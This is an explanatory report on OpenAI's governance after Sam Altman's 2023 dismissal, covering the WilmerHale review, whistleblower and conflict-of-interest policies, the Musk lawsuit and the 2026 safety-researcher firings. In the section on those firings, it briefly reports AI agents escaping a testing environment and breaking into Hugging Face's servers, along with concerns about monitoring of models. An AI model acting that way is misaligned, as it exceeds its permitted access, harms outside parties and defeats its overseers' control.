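# OpenAI's March 2024 governance reforms after the WilmerHale review

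## What did WilmerHale find, and what did OpenAI promise?

A nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and four days later OpenAI agreed to take him back. A new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the episode. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review had ended and that Altman and three new members would join the board. It also promised written governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous reporting line for staff and more board committees.

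### The dismissal and the return

OpenAI started as a charity in 2015 and restructured in 2019 so that it could raise private capital. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, three specialists in nonprofit law, describe how control worked in 2023. The nonprofit owned OpenAI GP LLC, which was the general partner (the partner with the power to manage) of the partnership in which employees and outside investors held their stakes. OpenAI GP LLC also managed the subsidiary that Microsoft partly owned. Investors accepted a cap on their returns and agreed that the nonprofit's board would govern the partnership. The directors owed their legal duties to the charity and its purposes. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The board had unchecked power to remove the chief executive, according to OPB's *How OpenAI's origins explain the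 Sam Altman drama* (2023).

Six people sat on that board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI's later documents call this group the prior board. Everyone except Altman and Brockman took part in the dismissal. In a statement that OpenAI (2023) posted the same day, the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered them in carrying out their responsibilities. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the company in response.

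Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave unless Altman returned. Aprill and colleagues point out that many of them had money at stake, since investors valued the business at $80 billion to $90 billion. Microsoft backed Altman too. Altman testified in May 2026 that the directors asked him to come back the morning after they fired him. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) also reports that he doubted a lack of candour was the full reason for the dismissal. On 21 November 2023 OpenAI decided to rehire both men. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

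Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without board seats. D'Angelo stayed on the board and was joined by two outsiders, Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce and Facebook executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. In messages to staff, Altman and Taylor promised an independent review of what had happened. On 8 December Taylor reported that he and Summers, who made up the Special Committee, would oversee it. They had interviewed several firms and chosen two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin.

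Neither Taylor nor Summers had voted to dismiss Altman, so in that respect neither was judging his own decision. But both had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back, and their committee later advised on whether rehiring him had been right. Altman had also thanked both men, in his message to staff, for having "put their lives on hold" during the crisis. This doesn't show that the lawyers erred, but it does mean that their clients had a stake in finding that the rehiring was right.

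### The review and its findings

WilmerHale spent three months reviewing the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and the termination of Altman as chief executive. According to the account OpenAI published on 8 March, the firm read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with members of the prior board, executives, the prior board's advisers and other witnesses. It examined management and governance complaints that had reached the prior board, and further issues its lawyers found. Current and former directors and many employees cooperated, and the firm briefed the Special Committee several times.

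The committee then released a summary. Its central finding was that a breakdown in trust between the prior board and Altman led to the events of 17 November. WilmerHale also found that the decision to dismiss Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and business partners.

WilmerHale found that the prior board believed removing Altman would ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. The board acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns. Yet WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", and that the board had acted within its broad discretion. It also found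 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The last few findings are consistent with each other. The prior board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but nothing he had done obliged it to, so the new board was equally free to keep him. The findings could therefore support both the dismissal and the rehiring, and they did not settle which was the better decision.

Some press coverage went further than WilmerHale's published finding that the board did not have to fire Altman. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) is stronger than the story itself, which reported only that the review cleared him of wrongdoing "that would have mandated" dismissal. In *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board as law firm’s review rips*, published in *Fortune*, Gerut (2024) wrote that the review had found that the board should not have fired him.

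WilmerHale's finding that the public statement accurately reported the directors' reasons means that they really held those reasons. The summary contains no finding on whether Altman had in fact been less than candid. The statement of 17 November also described "a deliberative review process by the board", whereas WilmerHale found that the board had acted in haste and without a full inquiry. These are consistent only if the firm's endorsement covers the decision and the reasons for it but not the description of the process. The wording of the finding allows that reading.

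WilmerHale found that safety concerns did not motivate Altman's dismissal. It did not certify OpenAI's safety practices, which were not the subject of the review. A loss of trust is still serious for a board like this one, because a board that exists to keep a business to its charitable purpose depends on what the chief executive tells it. If it cannot rely on that, it has a governance problem even when no particular product alarms it. Aprill and colleagues thought that the directors who dismissed Altman seemed worried about their growing inability to supervise him, and that if so they were doing their duty.

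### What the directors decided

WilmerHale supplied findings, and the directors judged that Altman should lead OpenAI. The Special Committee recommended that the full board endorse the rehiring of 21 November, and declared its "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman. The board followed the recommendation. "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI," Taylor said. The published text does not attribute that view, or any recommendation, to the law firm.

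The group that agreed unanimously was also very small. OpenAI listed three current directors on 8 March: Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Taylor and Summers had written the committee's recommendation to the board, and D'Angelo had taken part in dismissing Altman less than four months earlier.

### The announcements of 8 March 2024

Altman regained his board seat. Brockman did not, although Gerut reported that he had. In a separate notice, OpenAI (2024) gave the backgrounds of the three new directors:

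- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician, ran the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation from 2014 to 2020. Before that she was chancellor of the University of California, San Francisco, and led product development at the biotechnology company Genentech. She sat on the board of Pfizer and had been a director of Facebook and Procter & Gamble.
- Nicole Seligman, a lawyer, had been general counsel of Sony Corporation and president of Sony Entertainment. Earlier, as a litigation partner at Williams & Connolly, she advised Bill and Hillary Clinton. She held seats on three public company boards, Paramount Global, MeiraGTx and Intuitive Machines.
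- Fidji Simo was chief executive and chair of the grocery delivery company Instacart and a director of Shopify. She had previously run the Facebook app.

This board had far more experience of large organisations than the one that dismissed Altman, but less expertise in AI. In November 2023 Taylor had promised directors with experience "from technology to safety to policy". OpenAI said the three newcomers had backgrounds in technology, nonprofits and board governance, and called their appointment a first step. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who researches AI safety, joined in August 2024.

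The governance measures took up four lines of the announcement. OpenAI introduced them as improvements the board had adopted, but used different verbs to describe them.

| Measure | OpenAI's verb | Detail given on 8 March |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate governance guidelines, a board's written rules on its own duties and oversight | "Adopting" | A "new set"; no contents |
| Conflict of Interest Policy, for cases where private interests may clash with OpenAI's | "Strengthening" | No contents |
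| Whistleblower hotline | "Creating" | Anonymous; for all employees and contractors |
| Additional board committees | "Creating" | One named: Mission & Strategy, to implement and advance the core mission |

OpenAI used the word "adopting" only for the guidelines. It said the board was strengthening the policy and creating the hotline and the committees. Journalists understood all four changes as still to come. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* said the board "will" adopt guidelines, strengthen policies, create a hotline and establish committees. OpenAI partly supported that reading by adding that the expanded board would now prioritize improving governance procedures, but it set no dates. The hotline opened the following month, under the name Integrity Line.

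OpenAI also did not explain how the measures would work. It did not specify who would receive an anonymous report, what would happen to the report, or what the stronger conflict policy would require of a chief executive with many outside investments. A reader could later check that a hotline existed, but it was much harder to check whether a policy had become stronger, because the announcement described neither the old version nor the new one.

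### What outsiders could check

OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's full findings. The Special Committee, the firm's client, released the summary, so outsiders have only the committee's account of the lawyers' conclusions. OpenAI's text does not make clear what form those conclusions took. The company referred to briefings and findings, but according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), the lawyers submitted a report on the day of the announcement.

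The summary is still useful because it put OpenAI on record about the prior board's motives and the haste of the dismissal. Readers can compare it with the statement of 17 November and with any testimony or documents that emerge later.

Readers cannot see what the witnesses told the lawyers, or what standard WilmerHale used to decide whether conduct would "mandate" removal. The largest gap is that the summary neither names nor gives a conclusion on any of the management and governance issues the firm evaluated. People had raised some of these issues with the prior board, and WilmerHale found others on its own. Gerut noted on the day the summary came out that it did not explain what caused the loss of trust, which is the main question in deciding whether the prior board had good grounds.

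Taylor took questions from reporters that afternoon, and his answers went slightly beyond the written summary. He said the review had found that the prior board "acted in good faith". The summary doesn't use that phrase, though its findings about what the directors believed suggest the same thing. He also described a significant breakdown of trust between the prior board and "Sam and Greg", while the written finding mentions only Altman. He added nothing about the cause. According to OODA Loop, he repeated that the concerns had not been about safety, finances or statements to customers, and called the matter "simply a breakdown in trust". He said the board would keep expanding.

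Altman told the same reporters that he was "pleased this whole thing is over". He complained that people "with an agenda" had leaked information to harm the company. He also apologised for a dispute with a former director, which he said he could have handled "with more grace and care". He declined to answer a question about Sutskever's current position.

### The review as evidence in *Musk v. Altman*

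The findings came up again two years later in a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in federal court in August 2024. He accused them of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. OpenAI denied this and argued that Musk wanted to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. Altman's dismissal mattered to the case because Musk's lawyers meant to attack Altman's honesty. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the firing, ruling that they were relevant to Musk's claims (Eslinger, 2025, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*).

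On 24 February 2026, two months before the trial, Musk asked the court to keep WilmerHale's findings from the jury. According to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), he argued that OpenAI planned to present a one-sided summary while limiting his side's ability to examine the review's scope and independence. Jurors might then defer to a famous law firm instead of weighing the facts. He also objected that the findings were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert. His other objection was that OpenAI was disclosing privileged material selectively, when a party may not show the jury the favourable parts of its lawyers' work and keep the rest confidential.

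Koenig (2026), in *Musk, OpenAI Spar Over AG OKs, Altman Firing, AI Safety*, reported that the two sides disputed the evidence about Altman's firing, among other things, in briefs exchanged on 25 February. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not set out OpenAI's arguments about that evidence when she ruled a month later.

Her ruling, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), mostly favored Musk. OpenAI's witnesses could testify that the company had consulted lawyers about the episode, but not that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She reasoned that letting OpenAI strengthen its case with the scope or nature of the review "would require a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She also saw no basis for admitting the press release with the results, or a set of related resolutions and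 emails. She took no position on whether WilmerHale had done its work well, but her reasoning bears on how much weight anyone outside OpenAI can give the summary. The conclusions could carry weight with a jury only if the other side could test the investigation behind them, and she was unwilling to use trial time for that.

Altman's dismissal remained an issue in the case, and the jury heard hours of testimony about it over three weeks in Oakland in April and May 2026. Former directors testified that Altman had not been truthful with them. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Altman answered that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about "the misunderstandings". He told Musk's lawyer, "Clearly there was a breakdown of trust between me and the board," which is nearly the same wording as the 2024 summary.

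None of this decided the outcome, because on 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) quotes lawyers for both sides. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "a substantive one", saying it showed that Musk had held his claims back to use against a competitor. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called the time limit a technical defence and said he would appeal. Molo was right that the jury had made no finding on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission.

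## Does the reporting line protect employees who raise concerns?

OpenAI delivered the whistleblower hotline it had promised in March 2024. OpenAI (2026) says the hotline, called the Integrity Line, opened in April 2024 and lets employees report anonymously at any hour. The written rules came later. OpenAI published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a thirteen-page version in January 2026.

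How well these rules protect employees depends on what they report and to whom. OpenAI has now made fairly specific written commitments to employees who report fraud or harassment, or who go to a regulator. Its commitments are weaker for employees who think a model is unsafe, and it has made almost none to those who take that concern to a private safety organisation.

### The dispute over exit agreements

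A month after the line opened, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI routinely had employees sign contracts barring them from ever criticising the company. Those who broke the promise after leaving would lose all their vested equity. According to a letter of 8 August 2024 from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024), OpenAI released former employees from the agreements in late May. It later told a group of senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former staff, and that it had sent a further notice and updated the documents in July.

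In June, a group of current and former staff published an open letter to AI companies. They wanted researchers to be able to raise concerns both internally and in public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). An internal hotline could meet only the internal part of that request. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, alleging that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made employees give up the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

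Warren and Trahan then asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, how those cases had ended and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who made a report. They also asked which document would prevail if the Employee Handbook, which forbade retaliation, conflicted with an employee's contract. They set a deadline of 22 August. OpenAI included no such figures in either version of the policy or in its 2026 post, so the published rules don't show how the line has worked in practice.

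### What changed between the two policies

The 2024 and 2026 versions of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* differ on most of the points that matter to someone deciding whether to report.

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Officers, employees and extended workers | Employees, agents, interns, the extended workforce and anyone else providing services; in the EU also former employees, job applicants and others |
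| Anonymity | Available through the Integrity Line; staff may not try to identify the reporter | Available through the Integrity Line; OpenAI has no access to identifying metadata |
| Retaliation | Forbidden, even if a good-faith concern proves unfounded | Forbidden, with a definition that extends to isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities |
| Reports to public authorities | OpenAI "does not prohibit" them | Protected from retaliation, with no need to tell OpenAI first; legislators added |
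| Investigators | Unnamed "dedicated functions" | Typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security |
| Route to the board | "Certain categories" go directly to the Audit Committee | The Audit Committee may hear of serious misconduct, and the Safety and Security Committee of safety concerns |
| Deadlines | None; feedback case by case | For misconduct: acknowledgement in 2 business days, an update within 30 days, and a possible check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closure |

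The clearest gain for employees is in reporting concerns to public authorities. In 2024 OpenAI promised only not to forbid such reports. It now tells staff that they may go to a regulator, the police or Congress without notifying the company, and that it will not tolerate retaliation for doing so in good faith. It also points them to the California attorney general's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems. On paper, this addresses the complaint to the SEC about employees needing the company's consent.

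However, the 2026 version no longer includes OpenAI's 2024 ban on personnel trying to find out who had used the line anonymously. It instead offers a technical assurance about metadata and a promise to respect requests for anonymity. Even without metadata, a detailed report about a launch that only four people worked on may reveal who wrote it.

OpenAI's process for sending reports to the Audit Committee also became looser. The company previously described a process for sending some categories of report directly to the committee, although it did not name them. It now says it "may" notify the committee, depending on how serious the allegations are, which leaves the choice to staff.

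### Following one report through the system

Suppose an employee reports anonymously, through the Integrity Line, that OpenAI launched a model without running a test that its Preparedness Framework required. The framework is OpenAI's set of rules for measuring severe risks from a model and deciding whether to release it.

The report goes to the Compliance team, which manages the line. Under the 2026 policy, it could then be classified in two ways. OpenAI gives non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework as its first example of an "AI Safety Concern", but it classes an intentional violation of its AI safety policies, or any violation of AI safety law, as misconduct. Skipping the test is therefore misconduct if it was deliberate or illegal. An employee who knows only that the test is missing probably can't tell whether it was either. OpenAI does not explain how it resolves doubtful cases,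 so Compliance has a good deal of discretion at this first step.

OpenAI would investigate the report as a misconduct case. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, and it checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it to a team. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a rule. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, and agrees on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager". The employee gets an update within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances.

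If the complaint were treated as a safety concern, compliance and subject-matter experts would ask whether the right decision-makers had enough information when they approved the launch. If they conclude that it was a business or policy decision with appropriate people involved, they can stop there. They can also escalate the matter to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews models' capabilities and makes recommendations before release, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. They don't have to choose the board. If the Safety Advisory Group had advised on the launch, escalating to that group would send the complaint to people whose own work it calls into question.

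OpenAI states that this second process is "not considered a formal investigation in nature". The company sets no deadlines for the process and mentions no check for conflicts of interest. It promises only to follow up and to tell the employee when the review is over.

The company's reason is that safety concerns can involve good-faith disagreement and take a lot of context to judge. That makes sense when, for example, two researchers disagree about whether a safeguard is strong enough, because an investigator may have no rule to apply. The reason applies poorly to the missing test, because whether the test took place is a question of fact, and Compliance could close the case without answering it.

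### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that supports insiders at AI companies, evaluated the 2024 policy with outside experts, discussed the results with OpenAI, and later made a preliminary check of the revised policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that the revision met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations at least in part, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. Those three were a central role for Compliance, which reduces the role of company lawyers; a separate category for AI safety concerns; and the new deadlines. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already begun the revision when the evaluation arrived, so the changes that match AIWI's recommendations did not necessarily result from them.

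AIWI also called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published, but there was little to compare it with. Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its own safety framework, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published nothing. The credit for deadlines also needs qualifying, because OpenAI set them for misconduct reports but not for the safety category that AIWI welcomed.

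AIWI found several gaps in OpenAI's reporting system. OpenAI doesn't explain how independent Compliance is of Legal, HR and the executives, which matters most when a report is about an executive. An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no way to appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI also publishes no performance measures for the system and doesn't commit to reporting regularly on its use to the board, staff or public.

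OpenAI forbids retaliation, but AIWI found no language that makes the ban legally binding beyond what statutes already require. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", meaning they can dismiss them without giving a reason, and an at-will clause may override a promise in a policy. Warren and Trahan had raised a similar question about the handbook. Federal law does not fully protect employees either. The Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside their company and not to the SEC.

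AIWI therefore advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern internally. It cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting, since it may only be more common. The advice is still sound, because an employee cannot tell from the policy alone which of its promises a court would enforce.

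### What California law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, made some of this a legal duty. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a developer may not adopt or enforce any rule or contract that prevents employees from disclosing activities they have reasonable cause to believe pose a catastrophic risk or violate the law. Employees may report to the attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over them at the company, or authorised investigators.

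Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous, good-faith reports that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. According to the text on the legal site FindLaw, the company must update the person who reported every month on the status of the investigation and the company's response. It must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, with an exception where the report accuses one of them. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice in the workplace at all times or, in the wording on Counsel Stack, by giving each of them written notice at least once a year and making sure they acknowledge it.

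The law defines a "covered employee" narrowly, as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the definitions on FindLaw. An engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job may not qualify. OpenAI opens its reporting line to all personnel, which AIWI praised as a generous reading of the law.

AIWI judged that the 2026 policy has the core structure SB 53 requires, with an anonymous channel, a ban on retaliation and the right to report externally. AIWI also listed four duties that the policy does not mention: the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to officers and directors, the notice of employees' rights, and a separate procedure for allegations against senior leaders. OpenAI may carry out all four in practice, so the omissions do not prove a breach.

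The statute still matters to employees because it removes much of the discretion that the policy gives to Compliance, though an employee who had read only the policy would not know this. If the person who reported the missing test were a covered employee and the test concerned a catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have to give that person monthly updates and show the report to directors within the quarter, whatever Compliance thought of it.

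### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's commitments faced their hardest test on 1 October 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three people who worked on AI safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said that day that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026). The company later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specifics. On 9 October it described a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

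Two of the three had helped investigate a serious incident. In July OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and Korbak was its technical contact there.

The researchers gave their side on 8 October in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, each case looks different:

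- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation. He said separately that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He had coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
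- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking information to the press about the design of OpenAI's models, and none asked for their job back. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety groups.

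Later in the month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, identified the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had reportedly checked the three employees' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with him were set to delete messages automatically. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

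### Does the policy cover their case?

The three defend their ordinary work with outside experts, so the relevant rules are those on external disclosure. They did not say they had filed a report under the policy. Their letter does not mention the Integrity Line, and OpenAI's public statements do not indicate that they had used it.

OpenAI's rules do little to protect employees who take concerns to private evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research. The rules cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, legislators and other public bodies with authority to receive them, and OpenAI names no private evaluator among its outside authorities. Only the EU appendix goes further, noting that the law there may protect disclosure to the media or civil society groups in limited circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time.

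California law has a similar boundary. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who said that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He took no position on whether the dismissals were right. His caution was reasonable, since a company has a real interest in controlling who sees its model designs, and a private group has no public duty to keep them safe.

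The 2026 policy also gives OpenAI grounds for discipline. Its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties, improper access to systems and use of unapproved communication channels. If the reports about Signal are accurate, the last example could apply even if the messages contained nothing confidential.

But the word "unauthorised" is disputed. Korbak had a mandate to talk to METR, and Balesni believed that senior people supported his contacts. By Nolan's account, OpenAI had also given METR and Redwood Research access for six days after the Hugging Face breach. The policy has no rule on what employees may tell an evaluator the company has invited in, or on who can give permission. The researchers could have a case under the ban on retaliation, which covers action "intended to discourage you or others from raising concerns". But they would have to show that intention,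 and evidence that colleagues were discouraged would not be enough by itself.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the three shared. Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, put that question to OpenAI on 29 October. Constantin reports that they also asked who received the information, why sharing it was a fireable offence, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November.

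Citing the *New York Times*, the same lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI recommends raising most safety concerns this way, through ordinary discussion. If the account is accurate, the two employees needed someone with the authority to overrule a launch schedule, and protection from retaliation would not have given them that.

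## Has the conflict-of-interest policy worked?

OpenAI has kept its Conflict of Interest Policy private, so outsiders can judge it only by its results, which are mixed. The nonprofit's tax returns describe a more formal procedure after March 2024, and OpenAI reportedly turned down Altman's proposal that it invest in a company he partly owned. But Altman testified in May 2026 that, in dealings with that company, he had recused himself only from the decision to go ahead and the final approval of terms. No court or regulator is known to have found that he broke the policy or the law.

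### What such a policy requires

A conflict of interest arises when someone who owes loyalty to an organisation could gain privately from one of its decisions. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, offers charities a sample policy for handling these cases. Under this policy, the person first discloses the interest to the board. They may present the proposal but must leave while directors with no stake discuss it and vote. Those directors look into alternatives and approve the deal only if it is fair and the charity could not reasonably get a better one elsewhere. The minutes record the interest, the discussion and the votes.

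Having a conflict of interest is not in itself misconduct. A deal can be proper if the executive discloses his interest and disinterested directors approve fair terms, but this procedure never starts if he hides the interest. To prove wrongdoing, an accuser would have to show more than a conflict, for example that the executive misled the board or used his position to get his own company a better price.

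Altman's finances make the procedure unusually important. Jin, Dotan and Hagey (2024), in *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*, reported that he owned no stake in OpenAI and earned about $65,000 a year there, while many companies he had backed did business with it. He said he did not want wealth to corrupt the safe development of AI. Owning no shares removes one temptation, but it also removes a safeguard, because a chief executive with a large shareholding loses money when the company overpays a supplier. Altman would lose nothing directly, and he would gain if he owned part of the supplier.

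### What OpenAI has disclosed about its policy

OpenAI had a written conflict policy before it dismissed Altman, and it once offered to show it to anyone who asked, writing in its tax return for 2021, "Documents available upon request." In December 2023, *Wired* asked for the governing documents, financial statements and conflict rules. According to RightsTech's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024), a summary of the magazine's report, OpenAI replied that its policy on releasing documents had changed and provided only a financial statement that left out most of its operations. Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024) reports that a spokesperson, Niko Felix, said the change was made in 2022 and described it as normal industry practice.

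Three months after that request, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening a policy whose old version it had just declined to release.

The best public evidence on what changed is Form 990, the annual return that US charities file. Part VI covers governance, including policies that the tax code does not require. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for both 2023 and 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit reported that it had conflict-of-interest and whistleblower policies in writing. It also had to explain how it enforced the conflict policy and whether that policy was available to the public.

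| Tax year | How OpenAI said it enforced the policy | Public access to documents |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The Secretary reminded directors and officers of it once a year and answered questions | On request |
| 2023 | The same | None "except as required by law" |
| 2024 | Directors and officers must disclose potential conflicts, and each year confirm that they comply and fill in a disclosure form; the Audit Committee oversees the process | None "except as required by law" |

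A board committee with responsibility for the policy is a real improvement on a yearly reminder. The disclosure form may be less of a change than it looks, because OpenAI had already reported in 2023 that it required directors and officers to disclose their interests annually. None of the returns sets out what counts as a conflict, when someone must recuse themselves, or who can grant an exception.

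*Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line* (Jin and Clark, 2026) reported that the new board had created an audit committee to review directors' and officers' potential conflicts, including Altman's, but had never disclosed the details of the strengthened policy. The trial in *Musk v. Altman* began soon afterwards, and press accounts of the exhibits describe Altman's investments but not the policy's wording. OpenAI has not disclosed how many conflicts the committee has reviewed or how many deals it has refused.

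OpenAI did publicly fix one arrangement. The OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies with money from Microsoft and other outside backers, legally belonged to Altman. Former directors have complained that he did not tell them this. An SEC filing dated 29 March 2024, three weeks after the governance announcement, recorded that control had passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund. OpenAI said that Altman's ownership had been temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. If so, the problem was that he personally controlled a fund carrying the company's name, and the transfer solved it. OpenAI has not said whether the strengthened policy prompted the change.

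### The holdings disclosed at trial

On 12 May 2026 Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, valued at 31 December 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives these details:

| Company | Business | Altman's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Nuclear fusion | $1.7 billion |
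| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million |
| Reddit | Social media | Sold by the end of 2025 |
| Degree (Lattice), Humane, Software Applications, Trialspark (Formation Bio) | Management software, AI devices, AI software, drug development | Not reported |

The widely quoted total of "more than $2 billion" is correct but low, since the three largest stakes alone are worth over $2.5 billion. Altman also seems to have held only eight of the nine stakes at the valuation date, because he had already sold his Reddit shares.

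The total measures Altman's holdings, not his gains from OpenAI's business. Stripe, for example, could have grown just as much without OpenAI as a customer. But the total does show how often the conflict policy should have applied.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money in it, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his $30b stake in the company* (2026). He also holds stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, as the House Oversight Committee (2026) noted in a letter to Altman.

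Brockman's OpenAI shares give him a reason to resist overpaying a supplier, but also a reason to favour profit over the charitable mission. His share of Altman's family fund creates a different problem. When Altman steps aside from a negotiation, Brockman, as president, is the natural person to take over, but he also has an interest in the deal if the fund has invested in the supplier.

### Helion

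Helion, based in Everett, Washington, is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant and has no revenue. Altman testified that he first invested in 2015, while Jin and Clark date his shareholding to 2014. According to GeekWire (2026), which followed his testimony on the court's audio stream, he became chairman in 2015 and contributed $375 million of a $500 million funding round in 2021.

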